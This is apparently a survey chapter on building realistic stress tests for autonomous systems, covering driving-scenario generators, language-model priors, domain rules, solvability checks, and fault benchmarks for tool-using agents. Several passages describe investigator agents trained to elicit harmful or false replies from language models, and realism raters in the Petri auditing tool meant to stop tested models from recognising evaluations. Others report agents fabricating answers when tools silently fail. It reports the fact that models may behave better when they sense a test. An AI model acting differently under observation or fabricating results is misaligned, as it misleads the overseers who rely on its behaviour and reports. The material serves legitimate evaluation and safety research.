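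*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a model trained on 200,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. STRIVE works out six seconds of movement for the other vehicles before the planner drives among them, whereas this model has up to 64 vehicles revise their plans ten times a second as the scene unfolds. It also generates all their movements together, which reduces clashes between them. Without guidance, 4.8% of vehicles were in a collision during a run, compared with 11.7% for a simple rule-based traffic simulator, and the model's accelerations were closer to those of recorded drivers.

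Such frequent replanning needs a fast generator. A separate network first proposes six likely futures for each vehicle, and the diffusion model starts near those proposals instead of from pure noise, an idea from the 2024 method OptTrajDiff. Five cleaning steps are then enough, and each round of planning takes about 91 milliseconds. Using 25 steps takes 411 milliseconds and gives slightly worse results.

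For dangerous scenes, Phoolari and colleagues treat the encounter as a pursuit game, adapted from Versatile Behavior Diffusion, another generator first released in 2024. The program alternates between adjusting the attacker's plan to make things worse for the tested car and adjusting the car's plan to escape. They ran the same 100 scenes at three increasing pursuit strengths, and increased the size of each adjustment along with the strength.

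| Pursuit weight | Collisions with the tested car | Attackers off the road | Realism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| 30 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 |
| 60 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 |

The realism gap measures how much the accelerations and jolts in the generated scenes differ from those in recorded driving, so lower is better. From the weakest to the strongest setting, the search found two and a half times as many collisions, attackers left the road twice as often, and impact speed rose from 4.2 to 7.8 metres per second. Collisions came with some loss of realism at every setting.

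The realism gap grew by only a quarter, but this probably understates the loss of realism. The gap is an average over every vehicle and every moment, so one attacker's strange swerve barely affects it in a scene full of ordinary cars. It also measures only how smoothly vehicles move, so a driver who smoothly follows and rams another car would score well. Phoolari and colleagues' measures do not include a solvability check like STRIVE's, so the extra collisions at the strongest setting may be less useful than they appear.

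Guidance makes traffic somewhat less realistic even when it steers away from danger. Guidance meant to keep vehicles on the road and apart from each other lowered collisions from 4.8% to 4.0%, but raised the realism gap from 0.46 to 0.51. Any goal other than imitation moves the simulated traffic away from recorded traffic. A diffusion model mainly adds a setting that testers can adjust freely, and they still have to decide how much realism to give up.

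### A language model as the prior over prompts

For a language model, much of the environment is text, so the tester needs a probability model of text. Language models are exactly that. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use one as the prior in a search for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. They start from a behaviour y, such as a particular false statement, and ask which prompts x are likely to have led to it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

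p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, and p(y | x) is the chance that the model under test shows the behaviour when given that prompt. The last term, p(y), is the overall chance of the behaviour, which is the same for every prompt. Ranking prompts by p(x | y) is therefore the same as ranking them by p × f, with the prompt as the configuration.

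Nobody can calculate p(x | y) for every possible prompt, so Li and colleagues train a second language model, the investigator, to approximate it. The investigator reads a behaviour and writes a prompt. Its training maximises the average, over the prompts it writes, of

log p(y | x) + β₁ × (−log q(x | y)) + β₂ × log p(x),

where q(x | y) is the investigator's own chance of writing that prompt. The first term rewards prompts that work. The second rewards variety, since an investigator that always writes the same prompt gives it a q of 1 and earns nothing from this term. The third rewards text that the language model finds probable. Searches without it often end in strings of gibberish that trigger the behaviour but that no user would type.

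If β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the best investigator reproduces p(x | y) exactly. If β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 1, the best investigator always writes the prompt with the highest p × f, as adaptive stress testing would. The variety term thus makes the investigator sample from all the probable failures instead of finding only the most probable one.

Training has three stages. First, Li and colleagues feed ordinary prompts to the model under test, record its replies, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. Next, the investigator writes several prompts for each behaviour, and further training favours those more likely to produce it. The investigator tends to settle on one strategy at this stage, such as telling the model to repeat the desired sentence. The last stage repeats the training with a penalty on prompts that the investigator from earlier rounds would have written, which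 pushes it towards other approaches, such as opening with a topic heading that leads naturally to the reply. In this stage β₁ is larger than β₂, so improbable prompts are penalised less than they would be under Bayes' rule.

The investigators drew harmful replies from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on every item they tried from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and made the model state falsehoods 85% of the time. These rates show that the search works, but they do not measure how often users would encounter these behaviours.

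Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of the same researchers work, has tried to estimate that number. Its *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* presents investigator training as one way to learn in which situations a behaviour will occur. Its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce trains investigators to write realistic prompts and has used these investigators on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

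The same objective is a standard way to get such a limit. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, its value for a behaviour is at most log p(y), where p(y) is how often the behaviour occurs when prompts are drawn from the prior. Any investigator therefore gives a lower bound on the true rate, and a better investigator gives a higher bound.

If the refund agent fails only in its four configurations, its true failure rate is 0.0016 + 0.001, or about 0.0026 of all requests, plus a negligible amount for the 31 February reply. An investigator that proposes only shared names scores log 0.4 + log 0.004, which gives a floor of 0.0016 on that rate. Dividing its proposals equally between shared names and timeouts raises the floor to about 0.0025. Dividing them roughly eight to five, in proportion to the failures each causes, raises it to the true rate. But if the investigator ever proposes records that break the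 schema, the average includes the logarithm of zero and there is no floor.

A low floor does not show that a behaviour is rare, because the investigator may have missed the prompts that cause it. The floor also depends on the prior, since it measures how often the behaviour occurs among prompts to which a language model assigns high probability. Real users make spelling mistakes, paste in parts of spreadsheets and ask incomplete questions. A prior trained on published text may give such messages a very low probability even if a help desk receives them every day.

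### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

One remedy is to train the prior on real user messages. In 2026, researchers did this for the auditing tool Petri. They used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, to build generators that turn a short description into a message that sounds like a user's. Petri's auditor model could then call one of the generators while testing another model for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The test included ten conversations of up to 30 turns for each of five scenarios.

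The opening messages' realism win rate, which is how often a judge took them for the real ones, rose from 23% to 47%. But the judge was no more likely than before to mistake the whole conversation for a real one.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. It cited implausible user behaviour in 7% of conversations, down from 21%, but still often cited storylines that were too neat and conversations that looked like tests of harmful content. The judge's focus on harmful content may partly reflect a bias, since it also cited this sign in real conversations that it mistook for tests. It rarely cited an overly neat storyline in real conversations, so that sign is stronger evidence of a fault in the audits.

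Probability theory predicts something like this, because the chance of a conversation is the chance of its scenario multiplied by the chance of each message given everything before it. The generator made each message probable given its description, but the auditor chose the scenario and the descriptions. If hardly any user would bring a scenario, convincing messages do not make the conversation probable. The aircraft search had the same gap, because its objective scored every manoeuvre but ignored the chance of the starting position.

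### The refund agent under a prior

Adaptive stress testing can also treat the refund agent's own random choices as disturbances, since a language model picks its words partly at random. A path to a failure then has two steps, the configuration and the agent's mistake, and the penalty for each is the negative logarithm of its probability. A timeout has a penalty of 3.91 and the mistake after it 3.00, for a total of 6.91. A shared name has a penalty of 5.52 and the mistake after it 0.92, for a total of 6.44, so the path through a shared name is more likely. The 31 February reply has a total penalty of 16.17, nearly all of it from the configuration, and the penalty for the broken records is infinite.

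This gives the prior its proper weight. Developers often choose another weight. Rempe and colleagues balanced their terms by looking at a small set of generated scenes, and Phoolari and colleagues varied the strength of the pursuit, which has much the same effect in reverse. Suppose the shop's tester scores each configuration by log f + λ × log p, where λ is the weight on the prior:

| Weight λ | Configuration that wins |
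|---|---|
| 0 | Records that break the schema |
| Above 0, up to 0.08 | The reply dated 31 February |
| 0.08 to 1.29 | Two customers who share a name |
| Above 1.29 | A single timeout |

Each of the four configurations scores highest at some value of the weight λ. A very small weight excludes the impossible records but still lets the search favour an event that happens once in ten million requests. A large weight leads the search to the most common problems, where the agent seldom fails. The score ranks configurations by the number of failures they cause only when λ = 1. A tester who sets the weight by looking at a few results and keeping whatever seems sensible is relying on the personal judgement that the probability model was supposed to replace.

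The weight is easy to correct, but a prior fitted to too little data is harder, and its errors do the most damage on rare events, where most of the failures are. Suppose the shop fits its prior to a log of 500 refund requests. On average the log will contain ten timeouts and two shared names, but there is a 13% chance that it contains no shared names. If the prior uses the raw counts, the search then treats the shop's largest source of failures as impossible. With only one shared name in the log, the estimate is 0.002, which is low enough that the search ranks the timeout first. The chance that the log contains one shared name or none is about 41%.

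Statisticians often avoid zeros by adding one to every count, but this makes the estimates for very rare requests too high. If the prior distinguishes five kinds of request, the ordinary one and the four in the example, any kind that never appeared gets a probability of 1 in 505, or about 0.002. For the 31 February reply, that is almost 20,000 times too high. When the counts match their expected values, shared names still come first, but the impossible records move up to second place, ahead of the timeouts. In the 41% of logs with at most one shared name, the impossible records nearly always come first. A check against the database's schema would remove the impossible records but would not correct the estimate for the 31 February reply.

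Quantities such as the size of a refund cause a related problem. Suppose the average refund is 40 euros with a standard deviation of 30, and the tester fits a bell curve. The curve gives a refund of 400 euros or more, twelve standard deviations above the average, a probability of about 2 in 10³³. A shop that sells one expensive coat a week would see such refunds several times a year. The search would never reach them, even though the agent might well handle large refunds differently.

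The shop could use a log of 50,000 requests to rank shared names and timeouts by frequency, because the log would contain about 200 shared names. But if the 31 February reply occurs once in ten million requests, the log would have only a one in 200 chance of containing it, so the shop could not tell from the log whether the reply is that rare or never occurs.

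## Staying near observed states and obeying domain rules

A shop can limit its search for agent failures even if its logs are too short to estimate how often its refund tool sends the date 31 February. It can start from configurations in the logs and let the search make only small changes to them. It can also list conditions that every real configuration meets and reject any configuration that breaks one. Neither method requires a probability, so the shop can use either when a generative prior would be guesswork.

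### A cap on how far the search may go

A distance bound keeps the distance d between a configuration and an observed one, e₀, below a cap ε. For text and database records, d is often a count of edits, such as characters or fields that differ. For traffic, it can be how many metres a vehicle's path deviates from the logged one. For images or whole scenes, testers can compare the vectors that a trained network uses to represent them. STRIVE similarly penalises latent vectors that stray from those of the recorded scene.

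The tester always measures d from e₀, so small changes can't add up over many rounds to something far from the log. Each failure also comes with a short explanation that engineers can check, because they can see the real event and the change the search made to it.

A driving example shows how hard it is to choose ε. Suppose a log records a car's position every tenth of a second. The car travels at a steady 15 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of the car under test. The tester lets the search move each recorded position by up to one metre.

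This cap lets the search shift a single position one metre to the side without moving the positions before and after it. The car ahead must then slide sideways at 10 metres per second for a tenth of a second and return at the same speed. That takes an acceleration of 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times that of gravity, which no car can produce.

Suppose the driver ahead sees a ball roll into the road and brakes at 6 metres per second squared for two seconds. The car ends up 12 metres behind its logged position (½ × 6 × 2²), so the cap rules out something drivers do every day. It ends the braking after about 0.6 seconds, when the gap has shrunk only from 20 metres to 19, which barely tests the car behind.

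A cap of 12 metres would allow the braking, but also a sideways jump across three lanes. No value of ε allows the braking and excludes the one-metre jump, because the jump, though impossible, is the smaller change in position. Measuring changes in acceleration instead works better. The braking then differs from the log by 6 m/s² and the jump by 200 m/s², so a cap of 8 m/s² allows the braking and excludes the jump. But choosing that measure requires knowing what cars can do, and the resulting cap is almost a domain rule.

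### Small changes are not always plausible

The refund agent has the same problem. Changing one character turns 21 February in a logged tool reply into 31 February. A one-character change to an order's customer number can assign the order to a customer who does not exist, which the database forbids. A one-character limit therefore allows the shop's rarest reply and an impossible record. It also excludes the two configurations that cause nearly all the shop's failures, because giving two customers the same name usually takes several changed characters and a timeout replaces the tool's whole reply. If the limit counts changed fields instead, all four configurations are within one edit of an ordinary request, and a search that maximises f returns to the broken records.

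Conversely, ordinary changes can be very large. Nearly every pixel of a car's camera image changes when evening rain replaces midday sun, yet drivers routinely handle both conditions.

A small edit can still have a large effect. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten language models cope with altered task inputs. One part of the study grouped 67 edits to the tools of a single model, Hunyuan-3-High, by size. Rewriting a tool's description, the smallest kind of edit, lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 4 points for adding a tool that did not exist and 5 for removing a real one. Each group held only about twenty edits and covered different tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and raises no error, so nothing alerts the model.

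Some changes have no natural distance. The crosswalk search in Koren and colleagues' paper could use the Mahalanobis distance because a pedestrian's acceleration is a number with an average and a spread. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) searched for failures of a simulated highway driver by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. At every step, each vehicle could change lane left or right, speed up, brake, or carry on. Those five manoeuvres give 390,625 combinations per step, and braking is not obviously closer to a lane change than to speeding up.

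Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped the probability term and rewarded the search for reaching states that people would label dangerous. They graded the results with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe moments was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that rewarded closeness to the car ahead. However, the new reward did not require the other eight drivers to behave believably.

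A bounded search also reaches only what lies near its starting points. Mehta and colleagues compared their evenly spread configurations with two fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which start with a set of configurations and keep altering them for 12 hours. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, CureFuzz recorded 268 failures, 17 of them distinct, and MDPFuzz recorded 183, 9 of them distinct. The evenly spread configurations exposed about 54, all distinct, and covered more than a thousand times as much of the range of possible settings. The study did not test a distance bound, but one would have confined the fuzzers further. On the lava grids, however, CureFuzz found over 200,000 distinct failures and the evenly spread configurations fewer than 7,000, though CureFuzz ran far more tests there and did not check whether the grids had a safe path.

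Having more starting points helps a search. One that starts from the shop's log of 50,000 requests has many real cases of shared names, and small changes to those cases are likely to be informative.

### Rules for settings, cars and programs

A search limited by domain rules may try any configuration that satisfies them all, however far it is from the logged states. In Mehta and colleagues' method, AIProbe, the tester writes the rules in a file that lists each setting, its type, its allowed range, and whether it may change (gravity, for instance, can be fixed). A range can depend on another setting. For example, an agent's coordinates must lie inside a grid whose size can also change.

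Rules like these are easy to write too loosely. The lava rule allows grids from 3 to 50 squares wide and sets no limit on the share of lava. In a large random grid where an agent moves in four directions, routes across disappear once about 41% of the squares are blocked. If lava shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, roughly 59% of large grids would have no route, not counting those where lava surrounds the start or goal. This would explain most of the 68% that AIProbe's planner could not solve.

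For cars, the most common rule set is a simple model of motion, such as the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. At each step, the speed changes by the acceleration times the time elapsed, and the heading by (v / L) × tan δ times the time elapsed, where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. The car then moves along its heading.

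Hanselmann and colleagues (2022) use this model in *KING*, a search for collisions in the CARLA driving simulator. The search adjusts the steering and acceleration of the surrounding cars, so every path it proposes obeys the model. Because the model is a short formula, the search can calculate which small adjustment brings the cars closer to a collision. They report a success rate 20% higher than that of searches that use only the outcomes of simulations. They also trained a driving agent on solutions to the scenes from a rule-based driver with full knowledge of each scene. The agent then collided less often, both in new scenes from the search and in hand-written scenes.

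The bicycle model alone permits some impossible driving. A car with axles 2.8 metres apart and front wheels turned 35 degrees follows a circle of radius 4 metres. At 15 metres per second, that requires a sideways acceleration of 56 metres per second squared, nearly six times gravity, but tyres on a dry road grip only up to about 0.8 times gravity. A grip rule raises the minimum radius at that speed to about 29 metres. Limiting braking and sideways acceleration to about 8 metres per second squared each also handles the example from the log correctly, allowing the driver to brake for the ball and excluding the sideways jump.

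Checking rules after the fact is wasteful if most proposals break them. Pierazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe searches that change real objects only in ways that keep them valid. Their example is Android malware. A detector reduces each app to a list of features, and a search can easily find a list that the detector would pass, but that list may not match any working app. Dyrmishi and colleagues later tested whether such impossible lists are still useful for training.

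Pierazzi and colleagues start from a real malicious app and transplant pieces of code from harmless apps into it. They require that the attacker can make the change, that the app still does what it did before, that it looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and that the change survives any cleaning the detector does first. The transplanted code also adds features beyond the ones the search was trying to add, and the search has to account for these. If each change turns a working app into another working app, any sequence of changes does too.

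The refund shop could apply the same idea by letting the search change records only through the shop's own software. The search would sign up customers, place orders and cancel them, and the database would reject anything that broke its schema. Adding a second customer with the same name would then take one sign-up, rather than the several edits it takes under a character count. The refund tool's replies are harder to constrain this way because they come from outside the shop's software.

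One way to make tool errors realistic is to make the real tool fail. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, test language-model agents on real files, databases and a local web server. To create a permission error, they remove access to a file before the run, so the operating system refuses when the agent tries to read it. Three of their nine fault types can come from the operating system or the server in this way. Their program imitates the other six, for example by returning the message that a locked database gives. Producing a real error still doesn't show how often it would occur in practice, and Kaynar and colleagues themselves chose the 50% chance that a retry succeeds after a temporary fault.

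Rules also don't show how often something happens, so a timeout and the 31 February reply count equally once the schema has excluded the broken records. False rules are also hard to catch. The shop can check each rule against its logs and drop any that a real record breaks, but the false rule about calendar dates would almost certainly pass, because the logs are unlikely to contain the one reply that contradicts it.

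### Whether any agent could have succeeded

A configuration can obey every rule and still leave the agent no way to succeed. AIProbe's planner tests for this by looking for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner can use the same actions as the agent but does not share the agent's model of the world. It learns what each action does by trying it in the simulator. It estimates the number of actions needed from the distance between the start and the goal, then tries several random sequences of that length. If a sequence ends in a crash or another failure, the planner steps back and tries a different one. If it finds no solution, a plain search through possible sequences is meant to confirm that there is none.

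Mehta and colleagues attribute a failure to the agent if the planner succeeds, and to the environment if the planner finds that no solution exists. The table gives averages for 10,000 configurations in each domain, with agents that have no planted defects. The last column is based on the assumption that an agent fails wherever the planner found that no solution exists.

| Domain | Solvable | No solution | Agent's failures on solvable tasks | Share of failures due to the environment |
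|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 9% |
| Three agents, three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 33% |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 78% |
| Lava grid | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 100% |

In the landmarks task, where three agents must each reach a different place without colliding, a tester who skipped the planner would blame the agents for about 48 failures they could not have avoided. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 configurations, so the 78% covers less than a quarter of the sample. The counts of agent failures are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, Mehta and colleagues report about 54 failures for the undamaged aircraft agent in one comparison and 483 in another, and neither matches the 288 implied by the table.

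The researchers planted defects in agents to test whether the method detects faulty ones. Hiding the other agents' positions in the landmarks task raised failures on solvable configurations from 98 to about 4,700. In the aircraft task, the defects lowered the count from 263 to between 96 and 125, because the faulty agents flew faster and got clear of the other aircraft. An agent with fewer failures in a search is therefore not always better.

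They also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 configurations in which each agent would probably fail. In the lava domain, the accurate agent failed on 8,793 of them, compared with 6,815 in the even spread. That agent had solved every solvable grid in the even spread, so most of the GPT-4o grids probably had no safe route. Asking a language model for hard tests may well produce impossible ones.

In the aircraft domain, with 30 minutes per configuration, the planner classified 22 cases as unsolvable, but the plain search confirmed only 3 and ran out of time on another 22. Some "no solution" results may therefore mean only that the planner did not find one. Like STRIVE's solution check, the planner can also try an action and undo it, so it may classify a task as solvable even if an agent with one attempt and a limited view could not be expected to pass it.

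The planner also needs a simulator that responds identically every time. Mehta and colleagues had to leave out a walking robot because tiny errors in the physics software make its runs differ. The robot had failed in about 7,880 of 10,000 configurations, and nobody could tell how many of those failures were due to the robot itself. A simulated customer played by a language model would cause the same problem, because it can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

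For tool-using agents, testers can avoid this search by writing the solutions first. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) build each task as a graph of tool calls, using 270 tools modelled on real services. They list every valid route through the graph, including routes that use a substitute tool, before breaking a tool on the shortest route. The simplest tasks have no substitute, so if the tool stays broken, the agent passes by stopping properly. A configuration in which the customer's goal is out of reach can therefore be a fair test, as long as the tester has decided what a good agent should do there.

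### Faults from logs, fault reports and examples

Testers of tool-using agents also need some reason to think that the faults they test occur in actual use. Three benchmarks from 2026 address this differently. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) drew on faults that developers had reported publicly. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew on logs of people using agents. Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model worked examples of realistic edits and had it write more.

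| Benchmark | Source of the faults | Main check | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Public fault reports and published studies | Researchers reread every report; a model graded rewordings for meaning | About 40 points for misleading tool details, 30 for failed calls, under 5 for reworded text |
| Wang and colleagues | Logs of users and agents | Each task must stay solvable | On τ²-bench, score falls from 0.64 to 0.42 with tool faults and to 0.56 with user faults |
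| Xu and colleagues | A model's edits, following examples | A second model checks that the goal is unchanged and reachable | 22% and 26% of the clean score on two sets of tasks |

Zhou and colleagues applied 22 kinds of alteration to 199 short tasks, which gave 3,522 altered tasks. For each kind, they cite a published study or a fault report that a developer filed on GitHub. In one report, the model copied a user's typing error into the name of a tool, which crashed the program. When they reread their sources, they replaced two reports that did not describe what they had claimed. They acknowledge that four of the 22 kinds have only indirect support.

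The evidence for the other 18 kinds of fault is weaker than it sounds. They rest on 13 separate reports, and five of them share a single report in which two servers offered tools with the same name. The software froze in that case, so the model never had to choose between the tools, but in the benchmark it does. The report behind the timeouts describes agents that waited forever because nobody had set a time limit, whereas in the benchmark the agent gets a clear message that the call has timed out. A report of this kind shows that something similar happened at least once, which supports calling the fault possible but doesn't show how often it occurs.

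The benchmark's failed-call tests all make the agent's first tool call fail, so the 30-point loss applies only to requests where such a fault occurs. If these faults affected 2% of requests, as timeouts do in the refund shop, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points.

The scoring also affects the result, because after a failed call an agent earns credit only if it then makes the correct call. In 47% of its failures on these tasks, one of the tested models made no second call and often advised the user to try again later. That advice seems reasonable when the error is expired credentials, one of the six errors in the benchmark. In the refund shop, a second call after a timeout could be the mistake, because the first payment may have gone through.

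Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 196 reworded samples from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the original meaning. The averages were all above 4.7, and no sample scored below 3. One of the lowest scores went to a task in which typing errors had changed the names of a patient and a doctor, so an agent that booked an appointment for "Jonh" would have followed its instructions. The model that wrote the errors had been told not to change names.

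Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on altered tasks but left out all the failed calls. Its accuracy on altered tasks was 46%, compared with 40% for a model trained on clean tasks, and the two models were about equally accurate on clean tasks. The drop in accuracy caused by failed calls shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points even though the training included none, apparently because the model retried more often.

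Wang and colleagues' logs can show how common a kind of fault is, which a single report cannot. They chose kinds of trouble that appear often and make conversations costly, such as vague requests, contradictory instructions, and tools that return only part of an answer. They then searched for the version of each that does the most damage to o3, a strong reference agent, by adjusting the instructions of a language model that writes the faults. The only stated constraint is that the task stays solvable. Although vague requests are common, the solvable request that confuses o3 the most may be rare, and the logs provide no evidence for its exact wording.

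After the search, the instructions were kept unchanged and used on all the models. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, o3 lost 13 points from tool faults, the smallest loss of any model in the results, although the search had targeted o3. The faults may therefore reflect weaknesses that agents share more than quirks of one model. Tool faults did much more harm than user faults on these tasks, but the two did similar harm on VitaBench, another set of multi-turn tasks, where the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.32 with tool faults and to 0.33 with user faults.

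Xu and colleagues' faults are the least connected to real use. Each fault alters one of four inputs (the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions) by removing information, adding irrelevant material or inserting errors. If the agent can't finish the task without the missing information, it must ask for it, and a simulated user supplies it. A second model checks whether each edited task can run and be solved, but no one compares the edits with real mistakes.

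The results also vary widely between models. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 6% of its clean score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 47%. Each model attempted each altered task once, and the study used 25 tasks from each of two sets. The average loss is probably fair evidence that altered inputs lower scores, but the ranking of the models could easily change with more tasks.

Still, in tests with quite different sources of faults, agents coped worst with faults that looked like normal replies. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs, 38% ended in a made-up answer when a tool was set to return plausible but incomplete data, compared with 15% when the agent lacked permission. In 27 of 30 failures that Xu and colleagues read closely, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no faults were introduced, 49% when a tool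 returned an error once, and about 6% when a tool returned a wrong answer in the correct format. A prompt that warned about failures raised the last figure to 25–28%.

The refund tool's 31 February reply is a fault of this quiet kind, since the tool reports success and only the date is wrong. A shop that built its tests from its own fault reports would leave the reply out until somebody reported it. It would then be listed alongside the timeouts, with no indication that it is 200,000 times rarer.

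## Asking people and models whether a situation is believable

The shop could also describe each configuration to an experienced support worker, or to a language model, and ask how believable it is. A search can use these plausibility ratings to discard any configuration that scores below a minimum, and a tester can use them to measure how realistic a finished set of tests is. Both uses depend on whether raters agree with each other and whether their ratings match what happens in practice.

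A support worker would accept the timeout and the shared name. They would probably reject the reply dated 31 February as a mistake in the test, although the real tool does send it. The records that break the schema could easily pass, because an order listed under customer 48213 looks ordinary unless the rater looks up the number and finds no such customer. If that order passes, a search that maximises f picks it again.

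A filter also has to be very accurate when most proposed situations are unrealistic. In Keren and colleagues' airline example, about 7% of randomly drawn tool sequences could arise in a realistic scenario. Out of 1,000 random sequences, a rater that accepts 90% of the realistic ones and 10% of the others would pass 60 of the 67 realistic sequences and 93 of the 933 unrealistic ones. About three in five of the sequences it passes would therefore be unrealistic. A search for failures would probably raise that share, since it tends to move towards unrealistic situations.

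### People and programs judging generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022) made an early comparison of human and automated raters in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They studied five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier mislabels one. The classifiers read handwritten digits, read house numbers in photographs, or named everyday objects. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change individual pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations generate new images with a neural network, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and bends them.

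Each program produced 100 images for each of the two digit tasks. All except DeepJanus, which could not handle the object task, also produced 20 images for that task. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them looked at each image. They chose the digit or object they saw, or answered that the image didn't show one.

The study counts an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. The image does not have to be realistic, so a retouched photograph of a dog may look absurd and still be valid, because anyone can see that it shows a dog. Validity is therefore closer to solvability than to plausibility, since it means that a right answer exists.

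People are slow and expensive, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that check validity automatically, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both contain a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The network learns from the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilds similar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is called the reconstruction error, and a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training images.

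SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and chooses a limit that would reject only about one ordinary image in 10,000. DAIV instead needs a second collection of images that clearly don't belong, such as pictures of clothing for a digit reader, and chooses the limit that best separates the two collections.

On average, the programs accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%. These averages hide large disagreements in both directions:

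| Images | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits from DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% |
| House numbers from DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| Objects from Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% |

All the handwritten digits in the training set have a black background. DeepXplore often left the background not quite black. People ignored this, but the network could not reconstruct the background well. DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines that most people could still read, though they looked nothing like the colour photographs used for training.

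On the object task, the programs accepted too many images. The network had learned from such varied photographs that it could rebuild almost any image from small details, including images in which people saw no object. The 60% in the table is based on only ten images, because the two assessors disagreed about the other ten.

The 78% agreement is lower than the roughly 88% that a program would have reached by accepting every image, because people accepted most of them. A validator is useful for the images it rejects, and both programs missed most of the images that people rejected. The two human assessors agreed in rejecting 95 images across the three tasks, of which DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Thirty of DAIV's 40 and all of SelfOracle's 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and both programs rejected nearly every house number from that source. People rejected 19 of the handwritten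 digits, and neither program rejected any of those 19.

People also disagreed with each other. Two assessors gave the same verdict on 96% of the handwritten digits but on only 73% of the house numbers, which are small and often blurred. Each assessor accepted about 73% of the house numbers on average, and two people accepting images at random at that rate would have agreed on 60%. Riccio and Tonella left out the images on which assessors disagreed, so the comparison with the programs covers only the clearer cases.

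An image can also be valid without showing a failure. In the digit tasks, every search started from a picture of a five and counted an error when the classifier gave another answer, but the changes sometimes turned the five into a different digit. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a five, and for Sinvad only 9% did. The classifier may well have read many of the others correctly. The refund shop would make the same mistake if its search reworded a refund request into an exchange request and then counted the missing refund against the agent. A rater asked only whether the request is believable would not notice.

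### Reviewing each move of an auditing model

Reconstruction error suits images of one size and type, but a test of a language-model agent is a long exchange of messages, tool replies and actions. Testers have turned to other language models to rate whether these exchanges are realistic. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a realism classifier for the auditing tool Petri, which can review each of the auditor model's moves before the model under test sees it.

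According to Meridian Labs' *Approvals*, part of the tool's documentation, the program holds each message, tool reply or system prompt that the auditor writes while the rater scores it from 0 to 1. Anything that scores at least 0.6 goes through, as does anything for which the rater returns no usable score. If the score is lower, the program blocks the item and tells the auditor what made it look like a test, and the auditor tries again. The rater is the auditor's own model unless the tester chooses another, so it may overlook the same flaws that it produces.

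The documentation lists typical giveaways, such as a customer called John Doe, a company called Acme Corp, a sum of exactly $100,000, or tool output without the clutter of real software. These reflect how someone wrote the test, but they can also appear in real situations, since a real customer may be called John Doe. Conversely, the order that belongs to a nonexistent customer would pass if the name and the amount looked ordinary.

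The rater also receives the instruction that started the audit, because some suspicious cues are part of the test. Anthropic distinguishes cues that come from the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, from cues that come from careless staging, such as inconsistent tool replies. A test of whether a model abuses sensitive information has to give the model sensitive information, and a rater that removed every suspicious element would remove the test. The rater therefore judges only whether a move looks unrealistic given what the scenario requires, not whether anyone would encounter that scenario.

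Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding specific names, places and background, deleting phrases that drew attention to a lack of oversight, and moving the opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. It then compared the two changes on ten models, using two auditors and three judges. The judges scored evaluation awareness, here meaning how clearly a model stated that it was in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

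For Anthropic's Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios, 37.2% with the realism classifier, and 47.3% with both. These are relative falls, so a model that scored 0.20 before the changes would score about 0.105 with both. If the two changes worked independently, the combined fall would be about 51%, so they seem to remove mostly different giveaways.

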